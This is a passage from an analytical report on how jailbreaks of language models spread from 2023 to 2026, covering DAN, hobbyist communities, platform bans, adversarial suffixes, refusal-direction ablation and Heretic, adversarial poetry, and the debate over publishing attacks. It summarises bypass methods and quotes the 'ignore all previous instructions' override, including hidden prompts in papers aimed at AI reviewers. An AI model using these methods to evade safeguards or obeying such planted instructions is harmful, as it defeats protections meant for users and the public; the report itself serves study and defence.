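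After September 2023, more of the jailbreak families were appearing on websites, and two of the newest large ones existed only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues attribute this to users who had begun to package prompts and models together as a service and to use the older communities for promotion. The first version of their study, with data up to May 2023, had concluded that jailbreaks were moving from public platforms to private ones. Seven more months of data changed that conclusion, so there is good reason not to project either trend very far. In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues still first observed 42.9% of their jailbreaks on Discord.

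It's also doubtful that the same kind of jailbreak was moving. *JailbreaksOverTime* relabelled the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' published data and judged only about a third to be universal. Nearly two-fifths were single-purpose role-plays from FlowGPT, often long stories meant to draw explicit content out of poorly protected models. *FlowGPT* (2024) reviewed 165 of the site's chatbots in December 2023 and found that most offered entertainment, though some users were trying to jailbreak commercial models. Part of the apparent migration was therefore probably growth in sexual role-play. The site did have a large audience, with 4.21 million visits in June 2024 according to *FlowGPT*.

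### The November 2023 update

To see how long the jailbreaks kept working, Shen and colleagues tested them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions, 30 in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. They asked every question five times. The table gives the attack success rates, along with the rate for questions asked without a jailbreak.

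| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because some of the areas, such as legal opinions and political lobbying, were fairly harmless, and the model often answered those questions. For questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

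The June version hardly differed from the March one. In November the average for the large families fell by 85%, and 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 0.1. Adding a jailbreak now made the model much less likely to answer a question. When Shen and colleagues attached the failed prompts to harmless questions such as what 1 + 1 is, the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts themselves.

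Small changes to the wording restored much of the effect. Shen and colleagues altered the prompts automatically by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding spelling mistakes. The most effective kind of alteration raised the average success rate from 0.103 to 0.388, recovering about half of what the prompts had lost, and another raised the best prompt's rate from 0.477 to 0.857. Fewer than ten attempts were usually enough to do better than the unaltered prompt. These changes require no understanding of why the prompt works, so a user who had only copied a jailbreak could have repaired it.

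DAN took either days or most of a year to fix, depending on what counts as a fix. Users noticed failures within days and suspected that OpenAI's updates were the cause. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer had told the Post that the company was updating ChatGPT weekly. A new version of the prompt was available almost at once. The broad block came in a model dated 6 November 2023, nearly eleven months after the first DAN guide, and users could still get around it by rewording the prompt. In the meantime, the oldest of five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for over 240 days.

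The eleven months may overstate the delay, because Shen and colleagues tested fixed snapshots of the model, and OpenAI could have had other safeguards around ChatGPT. New prompts in the original DAN family had stopped appearing in October, before the update. But jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach the websites, so only the quick patches could have come in time to stop them, and users kept getting around those.

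Later models are much harder to jailbreak, so the speed at which jailbreaks spread in 2023 may not apply to them. About 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5. The best of three external filters that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the average success rate by only nine percentage points, far less than Anthropic reports for its later classifiers. The 2023 data also can't show how a jailbreak spreads when it takes a specialist months to find, because hardly anybody needed such a jailbreak then. Even in the chat logs that Creo and colleagues studied, jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations.

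Three prompts in the tests still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the November update. All three came from small families, two of them on Discord and one on FlowGPT. Obscurity would have protected them if OpenAI mainly blocked the prompts it saw most often, but the numbers are too small to establish that harder-to-find jailbreaks last longer. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from small families and only 55 from large ones. If prompts from large families survived at the same rate of three in 129, a sample of 55 would still contain no survivors about 27% of the time.

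## Hobbyist jailbreakers on Discord, Reddit and X, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, most accounts that posted a jailbreak posted only one. From 2024, sharing depended much more on a few well-known pseudonymous jailbreakers and on communities that outlasted any single prompt. Jailbreakers with large followings didn't have to wait for strangers to upvote their posts. DAN took about seven weeks to spread from one forum to a mass audience, but the best-known jailbreaker of the following years could reach more than 100,000 people at once.

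### Pliny the Liberator and BASI

In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a claim that the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had made about Claude Fable 5. According to an online essay, *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, his routine is to jailbreak a new model within hours of its release, sometimes minutes, and post the result on X. The company then patches the jailbreak, and he moves on to the next model. The essay also says he has no background in coding.

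His followers on X mostly see a finished result, while BASI, the Discord server associated with him, lets jailbreakers talk to each other. On a server like this, members can ask why a prompt isn't working or post a new version that works on a different model. Much of the copying and rewording that happened in Reddit comments in 2023 can happen there in live conversation.

Pliny's Obliteratus project removes the safeguards from open-weight models, and by June 2026 it had produced more than 100 modified models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the newsletter *AI 172 the first fable*.

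### From release to announcement

Pliny's announcements have dates, so one can compare them with the dates on which the models came out.

| Model | Released | Pliny's announcement | Interval | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About four hours | Not known |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | About a day | Had reported good results in jailbreak tests |
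| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | About a day | Disputed the claim |

The four-hour figure comes from the online essay, which relies on VentureBeat. The post about gpt-oss, which appears in Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025), describes the models as "liberated" and lists a drug, a petrol bomb, a nerve agent and malware as things they had supposedly helped with. OpenAI had said that gpt-oss did about as well as its o4-mini model on standard tests of jailbreak resistance. Both claims could be true, because such tests mostly use existing jailbreaks, while Pliny can keep changing his until something works.

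A claimed bypass is confirmed only when an outsider has repeated it and checked the answers. A screenshot shows that the model produced some text, but not whether the instructions in it were correct, how many attempts it took, or whether the technique works on other requests. For Fable 5, there is also some doubt about which model wrote the answers. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic has not confirmed that the system prompt Pliny published is authentic. The intervals therefore measure the time from a model's release to a claimed bypass.

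Jailbreakers' public announcements are a biased sample, since Pliny has much more reason to announce a success than a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in January 2025 that no AI company could stop Pliny for 24 hours, and the essay repeats the idea as a fact about all the leading developers. The claim was probably fair for the models of the time, at least for refusal training, but it is harder to accept for the best-defended models of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests, though the other two models tested cost under $300 each to break.

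Even so, a day is very short compared with 2023, when a jailbreak took an average of 23 days just to get from Reddit or Discord to a website. If Pliny's post includes the prompt, his followers get it at the same time as the developer. Anyone can then use the jailbreak until the developer fixes it. With gpt-oss, they can use it indefinitely because the model is open-weight.

### Why finders publish instead of reporting

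When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it also launched a $500,000 competition for people who found new risks in the model. Pliny posted his jailbreak publicly anyway. He writes in his posts that he "liberates" models, which suggests that he sees safeguards as restraints and has little reason to help repair them. Attention was presumably another motive, as it was for the makers of DAN.

Jailbreakers who want to help developers have often had no way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies run bounty programmes that require a researcher to be accepted and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A jailbreaker must therefore either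 agree to stay silent indefinitely or stay out of the programme, and many stay out and publish on X.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. He received only an automated reply. Some researchers whose reports are ignored in this way will publish the next jailbreak they find, if only to force a fix.

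Anthropic has since opened a different channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with the company, and report it to other developers. The channel pays nothing, so it will appeal mainly to people who want credit or want the jailbreak fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order, and they want the company to offer the same terms for other kinds of jailbreak.

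### Which community prompts worked in 2025

Pliny's posts are the most visible part of the hobby, but the best evidence on the quality of what others share comes from Gasmi and colleagues. Their software checked Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and some security forums every hour. It searched posts for 127 terms related to security flaws, and a language model then filtered out irrelevant matches. The 198 prompts that remained came mostly from Discord (85) and Reddit (62), with 36 from GitHub and 15 from forums. None came from X, where Pliny publishes, so the study provides no evidence about the quality of prompts shared there.

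They tested four OpenAI models and five Anthropic models. The table gives the success rate of the best of their 71 alterations in each of eight categories.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 4.9% |
| Harmless padding | 4.4% |
| Theoretical discussion | 3.7% |
| Role-play | 3.5% |
| Claim of expertise | 3.4% |
| Base64 encoding | 2.7% |
| Standard jailbreak opening | 2.6% |
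| Simple letter-substitution cipher | 1.2% |

Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the main threat and that it beats technical disguises on every model they tested. The first claim is only partly convincing, because padding a request with irrelevant text worked almost as well as emotional manipulation and involves no psychology. The second conflicts with their own results, in which OpenAI's models were better defended against psychological approaches and GPT-4 was unusually weak against Base64. The researchers also made these alterations themselves, so the rates show which changes to a community prompt helped most, not which of the original prompts already worked well.

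Prompts from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for forums and 1.3% for GitHub. Gasmi and colleagues think Discord does best because its members can test and refine an attack together in real time. That is plausible, but Discord's lead came entirely from Anthropic's models, where its prompts succeeded 3.9% of the time. On OpenAI's models, GitHub's prompts did slightly better than Discord's (1.8% against 1.6%). Gasmi and colleagues describe all of these differences as small. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because each prompt was tried hundreds of times, and repeating the same 36 GitHub prompts doesn't increase the number of prompts sampled.

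The exact rates may be unreliable for two further reasons. First, the models neither clearly refused nor clearly complied in 44.9% of attempts, and if one in twenty of those answers was harmful, the overall success rate would double. Second, Gasmi and colleagues seem to have tested near-duplicate prompts, which would give extra weight to whatever people reposted most. They report 199,368 tests, far more than 198 prompts should need, and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of readable files they had before merging near-duplicates.

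None of the prompts scored above 47 out of 100 on the study's risk scale. Gasmi and colleagues suggest that truly severe jailbreaks stay with criminals or governments and don't appear on public Discord servers. This may well be right, although a study of public servers can't establish it. The scale also rates jailbreaks as less risky when they are hard to find, because a third of the score is for adoption by the community. A jailbreak with full marks for harm and sophistication that nobody had shared would get 66, one point short of "high risk".

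### What happened when the platforms acted

Late in 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its main forum for jailbreaks, which had more than 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb, a small technology site, reported that the users got no warning. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with the site's normal operation. It is unclear how ChatGPT prompts would interfere with the site, and some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to sell data to AI developers.

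X changed its terms at about the same time. From 15 January 2026 they forbade jailbreaking, as well as prompt engineering and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that a model reads) when the aim is to override safety controls. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. Pliny drew attention to the change. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories, though it didn't say how many. It said the platforms appeared to be coordinating, but offered only the timing as evidence.

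People clearly continued to share jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb described Discord servers filling up with people from the closed forum, but again gave no figures. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* covers July 2025 to July 2026, which includes several months on either side of the ban. Bitsight found jailbreak activity in forums, Telegram channels, direct messages and GitHub repositories, though some of this activity may predate the removals. Nearly seven months after the new terms took effect, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described X as the place where many jailbreakers publish.

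To know whether sharing fell, one would need figures such as the number of posts and active members on each platform before and after the ban.

If the banned forum resembled the communities of 2023, a few members posted regularly and the great majority only read. The regulars had good reason to move elsewhere. Many readers probably didn't follow them, because joining a Discord server takes more effort than opening a search result. The ban may therefore have cut the number of people who came across jailbreaks casually without much reducing the number who made them. It also closed a forum that any developer could read.

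Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms, studied where jailbreakers were gathering in 2026. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* gives its main findings. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, calls jailbreaking a "cross-platform ecosystem" with a division of labour:

| Platform | Role |
|---|---|
| 4chan | Finding techniques and tools |
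| Discord | Developing them together |
| Telegram | Selling them |
| X | Promoting them and linking to the other places |

Reddit is missing from this list, although it supplied nearly a third of the prompts that Gasmi and colleagues had collected a year earlier. The ban may have worked and the activity moved elsewhere, or Reddit may be missing because Open Measures, according to Aliapoulios, concentrates on fringe platforms. The company sells access to its monitoring of such platforms, and its *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* promotes that service by arguing that threats appear late on the major platforms.

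The evidence for these roles is uneven. Both studies found that people develop jailbreaks together on Discord. Telegram's role as a marketplace fits Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, which counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services there in a single October and 10,339 on Reddit, but those posts covered AI services of all kinds. Aliapoulios told IT Brew that his view of X was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". IT Brew's account includes no counts for any of the platforms and no example of a jailbreak that moved from one to the next, so the division of roles is best read as an experienced observer's description.

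### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a jailbreak that worked on every model he had tried. He usually published his jailbreaks, but he said he would not publish this one. He was worried that it would lead to more model bans.

This was a reasonable worry. Hobbyists who jailbreak new models have a lot to lose if governments start withdrawing them, and six weeks earlier the US government had forced Fable 5 offline over what seems to have been a much narrower technique. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. The public had only been able to use that model since 9 July.

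The claim would be remarkable if true, because in tests by Gasmi and colleagues only about one alteration in six had much success against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But it isn't absurd, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone had found a universal jailbreak even for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's results, published five days after Pliny's announcement, are weak evidence against him because FAR.AI tested combinations of public techniques, not his.

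"Every model he had tried" is also only as broad as his testing. Claude Opus 5 came out on the day of his announcement, as Willison notes. Anthropic describes its safeguards as the same as Fable 5's with one change, so a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 would probably have worked on Opus 5 as well. (The change was to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is roughly what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June.)

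It is unclear whether anyone has since published, leaked, confirmed or fixed the technique. If it was still secret in early December, it had stayed secret for more than four months, longer than the 109 days the "Anarchy" prompts of 2023 took to get from Discord to the websites. It would also mean that an unpaid finder with no contract and a long record of publishing can keep a jailbreak to himself. That would be better evidence for the low-discoverability defence than most of what happened in 2023.

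Pliny's silence is still only one case, and an unusual one, because people know he is withholding a jailbreak. Hobbyists who never mention what they find leave no trace, so we can't tell how many keep quiet. Pliny's reason for silence also depends on politics. It would disappear if he came to think that bans were unlikely, or that publishing would no longer make them more likely, and the jailbreak might still work at that point.

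His silence also has a drawback, because a developer that doesn't have the technique can only block it by luck, for example by training a classifier against something similar. The existing reporting channels are also badly suited to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the bounty agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has told one developer to tell the others. Anthropic's newer channel does allow this, but only for cybersecurity.

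No one could have reliably scored the jailbreak on Anthropic's draft scale either, even for its uses in hacking. Assessors need the technique or a good description of it to score three of the four axes. For the fourth, discoverability, it is unclear whether a pseudonymous hobbyist who has told his followers that the jailbreak exists counts as a trusted reporter.

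## Research papers that became software

Pliny kept his July 2026 jailbreak to himself, which was unusual for a hobbyist and would have been at least as unusual for an academic. Academics generally publish the attacks they find, and many also release code. What happens after publication varies a great deal, as the dates for three well-known findings show.

| | Attack strings | Removal of refusals | Adversarial poetry |
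|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | July 2023 | June 2024 | November 2025 |
| Code | Released with the paper | Released with the paper | None, and examples withheld |
| Packaging | Test suites by early 2024, toolkits soon after | Ready-edited models by May 2024, a one-command tool in late 2025 | None needed |
| First sign of non-expert use | None clear | Press reports by May 2026 | Unclear |

### Attack strings that a program writes

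In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues described a program that searches for a string of characters which, added to a forbidden request, makes a model likely to answer it. The strings mostly look like gibberish. The program requires access to a model's parameters, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models and then tried the resulting strings on hosted ones. Some strings worked well on GPT-3.5, but Claude 2 answered only about 2% of the requests.

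Zou and colleagues warned the main developers before publishing, then released their code with the paper. They argued that the method was simple and that any determined team would have discovered it anyway. This reverses the low-discoverability defence, since keeping a technique secret achieves little if others will soon rediscover it.

Test suite developers quickly adopted the strings. HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests from February 2024, compares them with prompts written by people. A later paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), includes some of the HarmBench results. On a small Llama 2 model, strings made for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the human-written prompts. On a small Qwen model, the figures were 79.5% and 28.4%.

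The program compares less well with human-written prompts when it can't read the target's parameters, as is the case for anyone attacking a hosted model. On the largest Qwen model, strings worked out on other models succeeded 36.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the human-written prompts.

Two free toolkits for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do) also include the technique. NVIDIA's garak comes with ready-made strings, and Microsoft's PyRIT has code for generating new ones.

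There is little sign that ordinary users adopted the strings. None of the 11 large families in Shen and colleagues' data consists of them, although the data cover only the first five months after the paper. The jailbreak attempts in Creo and colleagues' chat logs were no more complex than ordinary conversation, which would be odd if many of them contained gibberish. But that is an average, and a few hundred cases could easily be too few to affect it. Nobody seems to have searched the public logs for the strings, though it would be fairly easy.

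Developers can also easily filter text so unlike normal language, which is probably one reason the strings stayed with professionals. Another is that making a string takes a powerful graphics processor, an open-weight model to work on and enough skill to run research code. Pasting in somebody else's string takes no skill, but developers blocked the published ones soon after the paper came out. For most users, a role-play in plain English was easier.

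### One internal direction and thousands of edited models

Arditi and colleagues' own finding spread much further. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. In all 13 open-weight models the researchers studied, refusal depended on a single direction in that space. When they erased the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one produced a warning that information about the benefits of yoga could be dangerous.

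Editing the model's parameters makes the change permanent. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the edit cost less than $5 in computing. The edited models scored about the same on most tests of general ability but worse on a test of truthfulness.

The explanation turned out to be too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions. However, shifting a model along any of these directions has nearly the same effect on whether it refuses, so the practical result still holds.

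The researchers described their finding on an online forum in April 2024, two months before the paper, and by May hobbyists were posting edited models on Hugging Face, which they called "abliterated", from "ablation" and "obliteration". Tools for making them followed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, lists a ready-made notebook for the edit and a small code library in its references. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates the whole edit with a single command.

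Heretic led people to publish more stripped models. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), people uploaded about 89 newly stripped models a month to Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

Heretic explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month, still well above 89, from other methods or from uploads with no stated method. According to 10a Labs, the edit required a working knowledge of a model's internals until Heretic came out, but this seems to overlook the notebook.

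### How many there are

Published counts of stripped models differ because researchers and journalists have counted different things.

| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Collections of model files that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Newly stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
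| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, according to Weidmann | Over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

Sokhansanj (2025) made the earliest count, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. His keywords included "roleplay", so he probably counted some models that people had adapted for storytelling without trying to remove their safeguards. 10a Labs had a language model sort its search results, but didn't check the sorting against human judgement.

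Weidmann's figure is surprisingly high, since 10a Labs counted only about 800 new models made with his tool by early March. Production may have grown very fast in the spring, but it seems likelier that he included other people's repackaged copies.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. But *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site at the end of February 2026, and everything 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards amounts to less than 0.5% of that total.

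Downloads are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million by September 2025, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Hugging Face had no figures for nearly a tenth of Sokhansanj's collection. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) gives Weidmann's own figure of 13 million for models made with Heretic. These figures don't measure the number of users, because a user who starts a new rented machine often downloads the same model again, and one download can serve many people if somebody runs the model as a service.

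Most of these models work as labelled. Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models, which complied 80% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. *Guardrails Under Test* describes tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The article adds that the edit can make a model perform worse and is harder to do on larger models. But people have already done it to Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters.

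### Why a fix doesn't reach the copies

A developer can train its next open-weight model to resist the edit that removes refusals. But the edited copies already on people's computers don't update automatically, and their users have no reason to replace them with a version that refuses more.

Removing a stripped model from Hugging Face mostly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet, and even they may find it elsewhere. Other accounts compress stripped models to run on ordinary computers, and 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. One popular producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies in total, while other producers' models averaged fewer than two each.

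One account that 10a Labs studied has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many it found. Without that number, readers can't tell how much removing an account achieves.

Hugging Face could still slow the supply of new copies. Only three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, which most people need to run a model at home. The site's rules forbid models designed to produce malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October the site removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others by the same person. According to Michigan Public, Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms start removing abliterated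 models more broadly.

### From edited model to ordinary user

Heretic made the edit easy, but people who only want answers can use a model that someone else has already edited. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, as such models were becoming much easier to install. Ease of installation therefore seems to have mattered more to ordinary users than ease of editing.

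Some of these applications don't require installation either. In 110 cases the developers mention Telegram, and some run the model there as a bot, so a person can type a question into a chat without having heard of abliteration. 10a Labs, again using a language model, classed a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious.

The evidence that non-experts use stripped models for harm is mostly anecdotal, because the models run where no developer can see them. Michigan Public reports that a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help getting past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. These are claims by strangers online, and neither shows that the person got anything useful, but the exchange about scam calls clearly shows a research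 finding reaching someone who wanted an easy way around safeguards, within two years of the paper.

### A jailbreak that one sentence describes

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer a harmful request when it is written as a poem. Their 20 handmade poems worked 62% of the time on average across 25 models from nine companies. They included a harmless example about baking but withheld the real poems, which they told WIRED were too dangerous to publish.

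Newspapers and magazines then reported the idea widely. Six months later, Michigan Public mentioned it as a passing example in a story about something else. The researchers had withheld a set of examples, but the technique is simple enough to describe in a headline.

Bisconti and colleagues also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. These succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with about 8% for the same requests in prose, so users don't need to write the poems themselves. But the researchers already had poems that worked and knew what to aim for. Someone who had only read a news story about the technique might do considerably worse.

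It is unclear whether anyone outside the team has reproduced the result from the description alone. Many readers must have tried, but they had no reason to report failures and good reason to hide harmful successes. Developers may also have trained newer models to recognise the trick, in which case a failure today would reveal little about whether readers could have reproduced the result in late 2025. A fair test would give volunteers a news story and an unpatched model, and record how many got a harmless stand-in for forbidden information and how long they took.

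Withholding the poems also kept outside researchers from checking the 62% figure directly. It probably somewhat delayed people who only wanted to copy and paste. CNAS proposes counting a published prompt as worse than a published technique, which is sensible for many jailbreaks, but the difference looks small for this one. An assessor would be wrong to give it a low discoverability score just because the original poems were withheld.

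### Users who taught the researchers

Jailbreak techniques in ordinary language have spread from the public to researchers at least as much as from researchers to the public. Shen and colleagues, Gasmi and colleagues and *JailbreaksOverTime* all began with prompts that users had already posted. So did some of the earliest papers, such as *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), which studied 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. For *WildTeaming* (2024), researchers searched real conversations with chatbots for tactics and then combined them automatically into new attacks. The human-written prompts in HarmBench are of the DAN type, and garak includes DAN prompts as well as the strings of Zou and colleagues.

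Techniques from both origins now sit side by side in commercial products. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, used Cisco's automated testing service to attack eight open-weight models over several messages. Role-play, which users were already sharing in December 2022, succeeded 62% of the time on average across the models. Gradual escalation, which Microsoft researchers described in a 2024 paper, succeeded 64% of the time. (Users had very likely been escalating gradually before anyone wrote a paper about it.)

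*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes a trick that spread among social media users without any help from academics. People reply to a suspected propaganda bot by telling it to ignore its previous orders and do something silly, such as provide a cupcake recipe. A widely shared but unverified screenshot shows a bot obeying. The paper calls this jailbreaking, although safeguards aren't meant to block cupcake recipes. It also mentions that the same kind of instruction has been found hidden in research papers, telling AI reviewers to give only praise, so at least some academics copied the trick.

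Nobody seems to have counted what share of published jailbreaks began with users. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) note that researchers no longer regard a new jailbreak as much of a contribution, and that many supposedly new ones are rediscoveries of known techniques. If specialists who read the literature keep rediscovering the same techniques, there is some reason to doubt a low discoverability score for an unpublished prompt.

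Removing refusals is different because few hobbyists understood the inside of a model well enough to discover how to do it. Once somebody had explained the method, hobbyists turned it into software within weeks. A paper is most likely to give users something new when they couldn't have investigated its subject by typing into a chat window.

### The dispute over publishing

Security researchers argued about whether to publish software flaws long before chatbots existed, and much of that argument applies to jailbreaks. The main case for publishing a jailbreak is that developers can't defend against an attack they don't know about. There is decent evidence for this. HarmBench used attack strings to train a model that resisted such strings much better than ordinary models did. Arditi and colleagues examined one string in one small model and found that it suppressed the refusal direction, which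 gave defenders a first idea of why gibberish strings work.

Published attacks also make shared tests possible. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI built a tool that tries to remove the safeguards of open-weight models, and it succeeded on all 21 models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). No single developer would have been likely to publish that about its rivals and itself. In Cisco's tests, attacks over several messages succeeded 26% of the time on one model and 93% on another, which is worth knowing before building a product on either. (Cisco also sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results.)

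However, shared tests become less reliable as more people use them. Zou and colleagues published a set of harmful requests with their attack, and the set became so popular that Sokhansanj avoided it. He was concerned that people might have used the same requests to remove the models' safeguards, which would have distorted his results.

Another argument is that the public needs to know how weak the safeguards are. Arditi and colleagues made it in their ethics statement, writing that agreement about the limits of current methods would help policymakers. Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, according to Michigan Public. By then, thousands of such models were already available to the public.

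The case against publishing is strongest for this paper. Arditi and his co-authors accepted that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models but didn't think it substantially changed the risk of releasing them. That was a fair judgment about specialists in 2024, since another team had already removed most of a 70-billion-parameter model's safeguards through further training for under $200. But it didn't account for what other people would build on the method. Abliterated models now outnumber models whose safeguards were removed in other ways on Hugging Face, according to research cited by Michigan Public. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

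Publication has also not yet produced a defence that would justify it. The Irish Times reports that Weidmann told the Financial Times he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This was nearly two years after the paper, so Google could have known about the technique throughout the model's development. With open-weight models, a published attack only gives developers a chance to defend the next model better.

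Some researchers now also do part of the work of turning jailbreaks into usable tools. Shukla and colleagues, for example, automated the choice among known jailbreaks so that a non-expert does not need to know which one suits a particular model.

Still, the paper isn't responsible for all the stripped models that followed. The most popular family in 10a Labs' data, which is behind 30% of the applications, dates from 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published, and its maker used further training instead. Without the paper there would probably have been fewer stripped models and fewer people making them, but a user who only wanted one that worked could still have found it.

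Publishing the finding without the code would probably have changed little, because the central idea takes only a few lines of mathematics and a competent programmer could have rebuilt the rest. Bisconti and colleagues faced the same problem with their poems. Withholding code or examples protects a technique only if the published description leaves out something hard to reconstruct. Withholding the search program, which was the hard part of producing the attack strings, might have delayed their spread by months, but ordinary users seem never to have wanted those strings.

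## What ordinary users do with shared jailbreaks

Few ordinary users seem to have pasted in the attack strings of 2023, although doing so would have taken no skill. Publishing a jailbreak only makes it available. The harm that follows depends on how many people see the technique, how many of them try it, how many succeed and how many then cause harm. Reports often confuse these numbers.

| Quantity | What would measure it | What reports often give instead |
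|---|---|---|
| People who see a technique | Number of distinct readers | Upvotes or followers |
| People who try it | Chat logs that contain it | Views, copies or downloads |
| People who succeed | Users' answers, checked for accuracy | Researchers' success rates |
| People who cause harm | Victims, or crimes traced to an answer | Number of harmful answers |

Far more people can see a shared jailbreak than use it successfully. Suppose that 100,000 people see a post, one in a hundred tries the prompt, and one in five of those succeeds. That makes 200 successes, and many of those people may have wanted only something mild, such as a rude story.

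### Complexity in 2.2 million conversations

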